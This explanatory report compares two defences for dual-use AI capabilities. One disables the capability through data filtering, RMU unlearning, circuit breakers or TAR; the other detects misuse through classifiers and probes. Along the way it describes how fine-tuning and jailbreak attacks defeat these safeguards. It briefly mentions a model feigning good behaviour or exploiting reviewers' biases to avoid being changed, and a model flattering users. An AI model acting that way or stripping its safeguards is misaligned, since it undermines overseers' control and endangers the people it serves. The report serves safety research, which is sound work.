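# Is disabling a dangerous AI capability easier than reliably detecting its misuse?

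## The two kinds of defence and what "easier" can mean

Large language models are programs that respond to written instructions by producing text or computer code and, increasingly, by taking actions on a computer. Many of their capabilities are dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, a model that can find flaws in software can help intruders as readily as the software's owners. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

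Developers have two broad ways to prevent such help. They can disable the capability by changing the model so that it cannot, or does not, perform the dangerous task. Or they can leave the capability in place and detect misuse by checking what people ask and what the model answers, then step in when an exchange looks harmful.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the network predicts how a piece of text continues, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error to improve later predictions. Developers count text in tokens, chunks about the length of a short word. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used 550 billion tokens to train research models with 6.9 billion weights, which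 are small by commercial standards.

This long first stage, pretraining, gives a model most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller set of data. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Their customers use it to adapt a model to specialised work, and attackers use it to undo what the developer did. The weights stay fixed once training stops, but the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes to produce an answer, change with each request. Some defences change the weights, while others only read the activations.

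### Removal, suppression and detection

Disabling a capability can mean removal, where the underlying knowledge is no longer in the model, or suppression, where the knowledge remains but the model does not express it. Someone who asks a dangerous question and gets nothing useful back cannot tell which has happened.

Ordinary refusal training is suppression. Developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it declines such requests. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, says that current safety training changes surface behaviour but not the underlying capabilities. The clearest case of removal is filtering dangerous text out of the pretraining data, although strictly speaking the model never learns the knowledge in the first place. Other methods are harder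 to classify. Unlearning is further training of a finished model, generally intended to remove chosen knowledge. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that it tends to obscure hazardous knowledge and leave it in place. (Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own models.) Rerouting, which scrambles the model's internal states when it starts on harmful content so that the output breaks down, is closer to suppression.

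Fine-tuning a model on dangerous material and checking whether the capability returns cannot establish whether the knowledge was removed or only hidden, because the new material may have taught the subject afresh. Better evidence comes from comparing how quickly the model recovers the capability with how quickly a model that never had the knowledge learns it. Fine-tuning on text unrelated to the subject is a stronger test still, because any knowledge that returns must already have been in the model.

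Detection leaves the guarded model unchanged. A classifier, which is a separate and usually smaller model, labels each exchange as harmful or harmless. A probe is a very small classifier that does the same job with less computation by taking the guarded model's activations as input. After a flag, the service can block the answer, end the session, call in a human reviewer or use a fallback, which passes the request to a less capable model. Developers may also verify users' identities and give some users a less restricted version. These access controls can accompany either defence.

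### Who is running the model

Most people reach a leading model through its developer's own service, and the weights never leave the developer's computers. An attacker can send text and read the replies, so the main tool is the jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak is universal if it works across most harmful requests in a domain. The developer can use every kind of defence here. It may have disabled the capability before launch, and it can also close accounts and monitor prompts, internal computations, written-out reasoning and answers. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists all four as places to put a monitor.

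Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains the model on them, and the customer then uses the altered model, whose weights the developer still holds. This helps attackers, because training can erode refusals that prompting leaves intact, and Tse and colleagues warn that it can override the safeguards of hosted models. But the developer keeps a good deal of control. The Frontier Model Forum suggests screening the uploaded data and comparing the model's behaviour before and after training, and the usual classifiers can still monitor the altered model's traffic. Probes are harder to maintain, because they generally need retraining for each new version of a model, and every customer's fine-tuning produces a new version. Screening can also miss harmful training data that has been disguised, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight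 AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists detecting it reliably as an unsolved problem.

A developer can no longer detect misuse once someone else runs the model from their own copy of the weights. The developer may have published the weights, which makes the model open-weight, or a thief may have copied them. Whoever has them can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can't read the traffic or close their account. They can also fine-tune the model for as long as they like, edit the weights directly and test each change in private. A developer can ship a classifier with a published model, and Tse and colleagues think this is worthwhile because it prevents accidents and deters unsophisticated users, but anyone can choose not to run it. The developer's only remaining safeguards are those built into the weights. Their value depends on their tamper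 resistance, which is how much modification of the weights a safeguard survives before the capability returns.

Developers also can't recall model weights once they have published them. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update to the hosted model GPT-4o was found to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It had no way to do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

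Running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and skill, which Tse and colleagues treat as a real barrier. They sort potential attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users who modify nothing to actors with the resources of a development team. They point out that someone near the top can strip a model's safeguards and post the result for everyone below to download, so only one capable attacker has to overcome the barrier. They therefore want assessors to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it, however safely it behaves at release.

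A model can also be stolen, even if its developer never planned to release it. If the developer relied on detection, the stolen copy still has its dangerous capability, with at most refusal training to limit its use. A company that defends a model by detection alone therefore also depends on its own computer security.

### Five questions in one word

To ask whether disabling is "easier" than detection is to ask at least five things at once, and the answers need not agree.

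One sense of "easier" is that the defence takes less effort to build. O'Brien and colleagues used less than one percent as much computing for filtering the training data as for training. But a developer has to filter before training begins, and Casper and colleagues caution that a mistake may not be discovered until the end of a long training run, when fixing it means starting again. A developer can add a classifier to a finished model at any time, but then has to run it on every request for as long as the service lasts.

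Another sense of "easier" concerns the effort needed to defeat the defence, which is probably what most people have in mind. Here the answer depends on the attacker's access to the model. A safeguard that holds up against someone typing into a chat window may fail quickly against someone who can retrain the model, so a claim that a defence is "robust" means little unless we know what access the attacker had.

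The two defences also affect legitimate users differently. Removing a model's knowledge of virology takes it away from vaccine researchers as well as from people who would misuse it. A detector affects only the people whose requests it flags, but some of those requests will be harmless (false positives).

The remaining two questions are whether the developer can repair the defence after somebody has beaten it, and whether the defence still works as models grow. A method that succeeds on a model with seven billion weights may fail on one a hundred times larger. Bigger models learn more from fewer examples, for instance, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether filtering must therefore become more thorough as models grow. With detectors, each harmful request that gets through does more damage when the model is more capable.

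The question's wording also sets a higher bar for detection than for disabling, because only detection is required to be reliable. Unreliable disabling is easy, and nearly every commercial assistant has a form of it in refusal training. The comparison is fair only if both defences have to be reliable against the same attacker with the same access.

### The yardsticks and what they miss

Research on disabling relies heavily on one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a set of 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions, of which 1,520 concern biology, 2,225 cybersecurity and 412 chemistry. Blind guessing scores 25 percent. The test is a proxy because direct questions about how to build a weapon would themselves help people to build one. The experts who wrote it asked instead about precursors, neighbours and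 components of the dangerous knowledge. To check the substitution, they used 122 biology questions held back as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

Li and colleagues treat a low score as stronger evidence than a high one. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge that an attacker would need, but a model with a high score may still be harmless if it can't combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. They also concede that the test is static, that it may reward memorised facts, and that relying on it alone could give a false sense of safety.

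The scores can also overstate how much biology a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right. The smaller of the two models that Li and colleagues worked with scored 65.5 percent before any unlearning, so this strategy would cover about half the distance from guessing to that score without any knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also used a reduced set of 868 questions, which leaves out those that other models could answer from the options alone.

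A bigger doubt is whether the knowledge helps anyone do anything. Two trials from February 2026 tested this with novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used tasks that people do at a computer. Novices with access to language models answered over 17 percent correctly, against about 5 percent for novices with ordinary internet access, and had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer. The two groups did about equally well on one test, of long-form virology. The results were less favourable to the models in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which tested novices in a physical laboratory. Participants who had models lost confidence in their help between the second and the eighth week, and people in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The researchers suggest that benchmarks may overstate how much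 a model helps an untrained novice, though more training in using the models might have changed the result, and the models date from mid-2025.

The trials are compatible because answering questions on a screen and keeping cells alive in a lab are different skills. WMDP is closer to a test of the first, so a high score may exaggerate the danger in biology. In cybersecurity, scores could well understate the danger, because a model can carry out the work itself and multiple-choice questions do not measure that ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software.

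Tamper resistance is usually measured by how much fine-tuning a safeguard withstands, in steps or tokens. A step is one update of the model's weights, made after the model has processed a batch of examples. Batches differ in size, so step counts are hard to compare across experiments. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, or some 30,000 tokens a step. With batches a tenth as large, the same number of steps would cover only a tenth as many tokens. Large counts can also make an attack seem harder than it is. The 305-million-token attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and Casper and colleagues say that thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost only tens of dollars. Neither measure includes the work of finding suitable training data, which may or may not be the main obstacle.

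Detection is measured differently, in hours of red-teaming, in which people attack a system on its developer's behalf to find its weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, cites thousands of such hours in support of one classifier system. A total like that combines the time of skilled and unskilled testers, and it depends on what they had to achieve for an attack to count. It also leaves out how quickly other people can copy a jailbreak, which may take them a minute even if the first person needed weeks to find it.

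Some researchers count attempts instead. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten tries succeed about half the time at prompt injection, which uses specially designed inputs to get around a model's safeguards. If the tries were independent, a 7 percent success rate on each would produce that figure, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.5. The same safeguard can therefore look strong or weak depending on how many attempts the tester allows. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they should succeed more often than this formula predicts.

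The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a detector flags. Developers can nearly always lower it by making the detector less sensitive, but the detector then misses more misuse, so the rate means little without the share of harmful requests caught. Even a low rate produces many false alarms in a busy service. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which a hundred are harmful, and its classifier catches 95 of the hundred while flagging 1 percent of the others. It will flag about 10,000 harmless requests, and fewer than one flag in a hundred will point to real misuse. A low overall rate can also hide frequent errors for a small group of users. Most requests have nothing to do with pathogens, so a detector can regularly block virologists and still have a very low rate across all traffic. Disabling a capability has no false positive rate in this sense, because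 it doesn't involve flagging requests. Any harm to legitimate users appears as wrong or empty answers, which researchers have to look for by testing the model's general knowledge and its knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

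## The case for disabling the capability, and how it is done to a trained model

### The argument from absence

A detector has to catch every harmful request, because an attacker who fails can rephrase the request and try again. If a detector catches 999 of every thousand harmful requests, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes a thousand attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. Rephrasing doesn't help against a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues give this as a main reason for unlearning: "even if they are jailbroken, unlearned models lack the hazardous knowledge". Refusal training only teaches a model to withhold the knowledge, whereas unlearning removes it "altogether", as Li and colleagues put it in a summary for the Center for AI Safety.

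The argument for disabling a capability matters most when someone outside the developer has the weights. A thief can run the model without the developer's classifiers, but can't extract a capability that the weights don't contain.

Some supporters of disabling also doubt that detection can work even on a hosted model. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) point out that anyone trying to recognise attacks has to anticipate endlessly many forms of harmful request, while harmful answers are a narrower and better-defined set. They therefore propose disrupting the internal process that produces harmful answers, whatever triggers it. They add that input and output filters are cumbersome, expensive and often still vulnerable, while a model with altered weights costs no more to run than before. Their argument is stronger against detectors that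 check requests than against those that check answers, since an output classifier also only has to recognise harmful answers.

Detecting misuse also often requires guessing the user's intent. A question about a software flaw may come from a student, the software's owner or an intruder, and the account that sent it rarely shows which. A developer who has removed the relevant knowledge from the model doesn't need to guess, but the student and the owner lose the model's help too.

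Removing knowledge from a model could guard against the model itself as well as human attackers, because the model might use that knowledge to pursue aims its developer never intended. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, suggest removing some of what a model knows about its own situation, such as who made it and how they train and deploy it. A model could use that knowledge to exploit the known biases of human reviewers, or to feign good behaviour so that its developer leaves it unchanged. The best candidates for removal are facts that even a capable model could not easily work out from scratch. Removing facts that it could work out given time may still help if the developer monitors its written reasoning, because the model would probably have to work them out there.

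Another advantage of removal is that researchers can test for it, whereas a detector's test results cover only the attacks that the testers thought of. To test removal, researchers take a set of facts that the model should have lost and that are unrelated to one another, retrain the model on some of them, and ask about the others. If the model can now recall the others, they were in the weights all along. So far, unlearning methods have mostly done badly on this test.

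### What supporters concede

Barez and colleagues see promise in unlearning, but most of their paper explains why it can't control dangerous capabilities by itself. The basic difficulty is identifying what to remove. When people ask a company to erase their personal data, which Barez and colleagues regard as the most viable use of unlearning, the company can identify the data. Nobody can identify everything that contributes to a model's ability to synthesise a chemical weapon. A model that has lost one synthesis route may reassemble it from the ordinary chemistry it was supposed to keep, or arrive at a harmful substance by another route. This suggests that removal is better suited to obscure facts than to general skills like finding flaws in code.

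They concede several other limits. Dangerous knowledge is often dual use, and a network stores it entangled with related subjects, so developers can't easily predict what else the model will lose. Unlearning can interfere with a model's other safeguards. In a series of studies, a small amount of fine-tuning restored the "unlearned" knowledge. This last limit is the most damaging, because the argument from absence works only if the knowledge is really absent.

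Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 187 works, give a strict definition of absence. Imagine that a developer trains one model on everything and then makes it unlearn the dangerous texts, and trains another from scratch without those texts. Chance plays a part in training, so either procedure could end in many different sets of weights. The unlearning meets the standard if, for every collection S of possible weights,

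P(unlearning ends in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retraining ends in S) + ζ,

and the same holds with the two procedures exchanged. P stands for probability, and ε and ζ are small numbers that set how far the procedures may differ. If both are zero, nobody could tell the unlearned model from one that had never seen the texts. Meeting the standard exactly usually means retraining from scratch, which is too expensive for large models, so researchers rely on approximations. Zhang and colleagues found that these are prone to shallow forgetting, in which the model does badly on a test of the subject but a small change to its weights restores the knowledge.

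Unlike data filtering, the three methods below start from a trained model. In each, the developer defines a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. Whether a method removes knowledge or suppresses it depends largely on what its loss measures.

### RMU: scrambling one layer

Li and colleagues published the WMDP test together with an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer takes as input. RMU changes the model's weights so that one early layer produces useless activations whenever the text is hazardous.

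The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, chooses a layer, and draws a random list of numbers, u, scaled to length 1. This list stays the same throughout training. The developer also needs two bodies of text. For biology, Li and colleagues took the hazardous text from the research papers behind the WMDP questions and the harmless text from Wikipedia. Let h(t) be the activations that the model in training produces for token t at the chosen layer, and h₀(t) the activations of the frozen copy. Then:

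forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens of the hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens of the harmless text

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The squared bars stand for squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries in the two lists. The constant c sets how large the scrambled activations should be, and α sets how heavily the loss penalises changes to the activations on harmless text. For Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with about seven billion weights, Li and colleagues chose layer 7, c = 6.5 and α = 1,200. They changed the weights only in that layer and the two before it.

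Suppose a model is given the questions "How can I synthesize anthrax?" and "How can I culture yeast?", and its layer 7 produces two numbers per token instead of thousands. Let u be (0.6, 0.8), which makes the target c·u equal to (3.9, 5.2). The original activations are (1, −1) for "anthrax" and (0.5, 0.2) for "yeast". The forget loss for "anthrax" starts at (1 − 3.9)² + (−1 − 5.2)², or about 46.9, and the retain loss for "yeast" starts at zero because nothing has changed yet. Suppose training then moves "anthrax" to (3.5, 4.8), which cuts its forget loss to 0.32, but also shifts "yeast" to (0.6, 0.2). The retain loss is only 0.01, but multiplied by 1,200 it adds 12 to the total. Further training will therefore mostly push "yeast" back to where it was.

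The large α keeps the activations nearly unchanged on the words that the two questions share. The model reads from left to right, so "How can I" produces the same activations in both. The forget loss pulls these activations towards the target while the retain loss holds them in place. If the words are equally common in both bodies of text, the total loss is lowest when the activations move 1/1,201 of the way towards the target. The scrambling therefore begins only where the text becomes recognisably hazardous.

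When somebody later asks the anthrax question, the layers after the seventh receive nearly the same list of oversized numbers for every hazardous word. That list no longer distinguishes one fact from another, so the model produces gibberish or, on a multiple-choice test, scores close to chance. It handles the yeast question almost as before. An earlier version of the method steered activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding, but Li and colleagues found that the effect came from the size of the activations and that the direction hardly mattered.

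Li and colleagues measured the results on the final version of WMDP, which they had cut to 3,668 questions. Zephyr-7B's biology score fell from 63.7 to 31.2 percent and its cybersecurity score from 44.0 to 28.2 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent, although its score on the virology section dropped to about the level of guessing. With the larger Yi-34B, the biology score fell from 75.3 to 30.7 percent and the MMLU score from 72.6 to 70.6 percent. They did not try to make the models unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability, and Zephyr's chemistry score did not change.

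They also tried an automated search for jailbreaks on two questions. It succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but against the unlearned version it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. Two questions are a small sample, but this is what the argument from absence predicts.

Even so, the loss rewards suppressing knowledge and doesn't measure whether it is still in the weights. The loss can fall close to zero while the later layers, whose weights RMU never changes, keep everything they had. Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by training simple probes on the activations of every layer, and these did little better than chance. That doesn't show the knowledge is gone, because scrambled activations would defeat a simple probe even if the weights still held the facts. Li and colleagues write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates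 knowledge more than unlearns it", and when they fine-tuned an unlearned model on hacking texts, its cybersecurity score recovered. A later analysis, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, reaches the conclusion in its title. Researchers still compare new methods with RMU, most recently in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which presents a method that lowers WMDP scores further.

Li and colleagues designed RMU for hosted models, where attackers can't retrain the weights themselves. If customers can fine-tune the model through the service, they propose that the developer apply unlearning after fine-tuning, just before deploying the model. Suppression may be enough in that setting if it withstands prompting.

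### Circuit breakers: rerouting harmful answers

Zou and colleagues extended the same idea from hazardous knowledge to harmful answers in general. They call their method circuit breaking and recommend a version called representation rerouting. When the model starts a harmful answer, its activations are supposed to shift away from the states that would let it continue.

This method also needs two bodies of text. The harmful set consists of requests and answers that Zou and colleagues generated with a model that had no safeguards. Many models would refuse such requests, and training on refusals would miss the point, so for these models they deleted the request and kept only the harmful answer. The method then acts on the state of a model that is already producing harmful content, however it got there. The harmless set contains ordinary conversations and, for models that already refuse well,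 examples of proper refusals. With h and h₀ again standing for the activations of the changed and the original model, and x for a piece of text:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x))) on harmful text

retain loss = ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖ on harmless text

total loss = k(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + k(t/2T) × retain loss

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations, each treated as an arrow. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Because of the maximum with zero, turning the new arrow beyond a right angle does not reduce the loss further. RMU pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards one random target, whereas rerouting only requires the new activations to point at least 90 degrees away from the old ones. The constant k sets the overall scale, t is the current training step and T is the total number of steps. At first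 nearly all the weight is on rerouting, and by the last step the two losses count equally.

The method takes little compute. Zou and colleagues applied it at layers 10 and 20 of two open-weight models, using 150 training steps that took 20 minutes on a single chip. They then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests, averaged over nine kinds of attack and plain requests with no attack. The rate fell from 38.1 to 3.8 percent for Llama-3-8B and from 76.7 to 9.8 percent for Mistral-7B. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversational ability, Llama went from 8.05 to 8.00 and Mistral from 7.60 to 7.53. An existing version of Mistral trained against one specific attack still complied 31.7 percent of the time and scored 6.00 on MT-Bench. A month later, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reported complete success with a stronger form of one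 of the nine attacks, though that attack requires access that users of a hosted model don't have.

Zou and colleagues also ran a rare direct comparison between disabling and detection. They trained probes on the same two bodies of text and stopped the model whenever a probe flagged a token of its answer. To make the comparison fair, they set the threshold so that the probes blocked about as many harmless requests as the rerouted model refused. Over five of the ten settings, the better probe on Llama let through 6.8 percent of harmful requests, and rerouting let through 3.1 percent. On Mistral the figures were 14.3 and 11.2 percent. Both defences stopped most of the harmful requests that the original models had let through. The attackers didn't know about the probes, which might have done worse against someone trying to fool them.

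There is some support for the claim that rerouting works regardless of the attack, since the training set contained none of the attacks. But the method depends on which harms the training set contains. When Zou and colleagues trained on a single category of harm, protection was strong within that category and weaker in categories that resembled it less. The developer therefore still has to list harms, though not attacks. Zou and colleagues also restricted their claims to single-turn conversations and to content that a model should never produce, which leaves out most dual-use requests.

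Rerouting is also a form of suppression. Its loss measures the direction of the activations at two layers, and a model can minimize it without losing any facts. Someone with the weights can then try to restore the original activations through training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) found that after fine-tuning, the rerouted Llama model complied with 84.8 percent of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5 percent for the same model with ordinary refusal training.

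### TAR: rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa and colleagues wanted a safeguard that would survive such fine-tuning. They assume an attacker who has the weights and can change them freely, but has limited compute, for example enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. They set a limit because an attacker with a large fraction of the original training compute could train a new model without safeguards. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model to resist them.

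It begins with an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, this is a relative of RMU that pushes each hazardous token towards a random list of its own. Then the algorithm repeats the following cycle 750 times. It makes a copy of the current model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. At several points along the way, it measures how well the copy predicts a fresh batch of hazardous text. It calculates which change in the weights would have made those predictions less informative, and applies that change to the model itself, not to the copy. In the same update, it corrects any drift on harmless text. Tracing how each original weight affects the outcome through 64 steps of training would cost too much, so the algorithm treats the shift caused by the attack as a fixed amount. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise

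λ₁ × average of [−H(A(θ))] + λ₂ × R(θ).

A(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and the average is taken over different attacks. H is the entropy of the attacked model's predictions on hazardous text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to token i as the next token, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one token has probability 1 and highest when all tokens have equal probability. R(θ), the retain loss, is the model's ordinary prediction error on harmless text plus the squared distance between its activations and those it had before this stage of training. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the entropy and the retain loss, and were 4 and 1 for biology.

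The choice of entropy mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues instead trained the model to maximize the attacker's prediction error, it learned to make the error spike in the attacker's first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. With entropy, the model eventually learned to resist the simulated attacks from start to finish.

The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B, in percent. The last column averages results over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. General knowledge is the MMLU score without the subjects closest to the one the safeguard covers.

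| Subject | Safeguard | General knowledge | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Biology | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Biology | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | None | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Chemistry | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
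| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

Before any attack, RMU and TAR look about equally good. After the attacks, the RMU model has most of its dangerous knowledge back, while the TAR model still scores fairly close to guessing. However, TAR lowers general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points, far more than RMU does. A developer can trade some resistance to attack for more general knowledge. With λ₁ at 1 instead of 4, the biology model scored 62.5 percent on general knowledge, but its WMDP score after the attacks rose to 39.9. TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. The model still complied with 63.9 percent of harmful requests after fine-tuning, and its MT-Bench score fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

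TAR's loss doesn't reward removing knowledge either, and in one respect it penalises removal. A model that had never seen any virology would still learn some from 64 steps of fine-tuning on virology papers. Its predictions would become more confident, so their entropy would fall and TAR's loss would rise. To get a low loss, the model has to be hard to teach, and lacking the knowledge isn't enough. Tamirisa and colleagues report a side effect that fits this reading. Where TAR kept the score on dangerous knowledge low after an attack, the model's general knowledge was low too, so the fine-tuning had damaged the model rather than just failing to teach it. They consider this the attacker's problem, but a legitimate user whose data happened to include some hazardous text would have it too. Fine-tuning on economics, an unrelated subject, worked normally and raised the biology score by only two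 points.

For an open-weight model, resistance to fine-tuning may matter more than a lack of dangerous knowledge, since anyone can try to train that knowledge in. But the protection depends on which attacks the developer included in training. When Tamirisa and colleagues left out one type of attack, it raised the model's biology score to 58.7 percent. When they included it, the score was 29.7 percent. Resistance also varied against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from those used in training. After another group's tests, Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that resistance becomes unreliable somewhere between 500 and 1,000 fine-tuning steps. TAR therefore requires the developer to foresee attacks, which disabling the capability was supposed to make unnecessary. Tamirisa and colleagues claim only that TAR increases the resources an attacker initially needs, and they expect that attackers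 can eventually get around it.

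## The case for leaving the capability in and detecting misuse

RMU, circuit breakers and TAR all withhold a capability from every user of a model to keep it from the few who would misuse it. Supporters of detection think the loss outweighs the benefit when legitimate users need the same knowledge as misusers.

### Why the capability might be worth keeping

Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives this example, along with captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A model that had lost its knowledge of pathogens and toxins would be of little use to either group of scientists. Anthropic has a stake in the argument because it sells access to its Claude models under safeguards that rely heavily on detection, but the examples hold regardless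 of who gives them.

Computer security has the same problem. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems, and a tester may ask a model for exactly what an intruder would. Anthropic makes this point in describing the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. The two cases differ in context, such as who is doing the work and who authorised it. A developer who removes the capability removes it for both, because everyone gets the same weights. The operator of a service knows at least something about the context, such as which account sent the request, what else that account has asked for and whether anyone has vetted its owner.

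A classifier that works from the text of one conversation has less information. Anthropic concedes that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, so it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model. For a biologist, this was close to having the capability disabled, but it was easier to undo. Without having to change Fable 5 itself, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it over several weeks, and in August 2026 began letting many more harmless requests through.

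Leaving the capability in also lets a developer offer the same model to different people under different restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single set of weights with two sets of safeguards, the looser one for vetted users. A developer that removed the capability would have to maintain two models to serve both groups.

Restrictions can vary by subject too. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

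- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw)
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems
- benign use, such as fixing known flaws

Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block everything prohibited or high-risk. They also block a large part of the low-risk category as a safety margin, which Anthropic can adjust. Anthropic kept Fable 5's biology safeguards for Fable 5.1. In cybersecurity, it chose a wider margin because the model was more capable, but it let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Unlearning is hard to adjust this finely because of the entanglement that Barez and colleagues describe.

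### How much a detector has to catch

If an attacker needs a great deal of help, a detector does not have to catch every harmful request, contrary to the argument from absence. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a non-expert trying to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need answers to dozens of queries over weeks or months.

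*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), another Anthropic study, illustrates this with a simple model. An attacker has to complete N steps in sequence. At each step, the guarded model has a 60 percent chance of giving a detailed answer and otherwise gives only partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers at every step is 0.6ᴺ, which is about 0.6 percent for ten steps and 0.004 percent for twenty.

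The model treats the steps as independent, which favors the defender. Someone with a universal jailbreak can get answers to nearly all the steps, which is why Anthropic designs its classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks. The reasoning also doesn't cover harms that take little help, and Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against these. An intruder may need only one working exploit, so this part of the case for detection is stronger for biological weapons than for cyberattacks.

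### From a written list to a classifier

Sharma and colleagues build their classifiers from a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and naming common medications. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a short summary of the research, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Without the permitted list, the classifier flags too many harmless requests.

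Sharma and colleagues then turn the constitution into training data. A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse writes requests covering all the categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals. The researchers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks, and they add harmless requests collected by contractors to reduce false positives.

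They fine-tune two language models on these data. The input classifier labels the user's whole prompt. The output classifier has a harder job, because users see an answer while the model is still producing it. After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, and the service cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. The loss for an answer of T tokens is

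λ × (next-token loss) + Σ BCE(y, pₜ), summed over t = 1 to T.

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate of y after t tokens. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is −log pₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so it is small when pₜ is close to y. The next-token loss is the model's ordinary prediction error. Sharma and colleagues include it, with weight λ, to keep the classifier from fitting its training examples too closely.

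A service can't take back a decision to cut off an answer, so in practice the highest estimate so far determines whether the answer is cut off. Training on the highest estimate from the start can be unstable, so Sharma and colleagues begin with each token's own estimate and gradually shift to the highest one.

If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. The developer still has to think of the danger first, as with circuit breakers.

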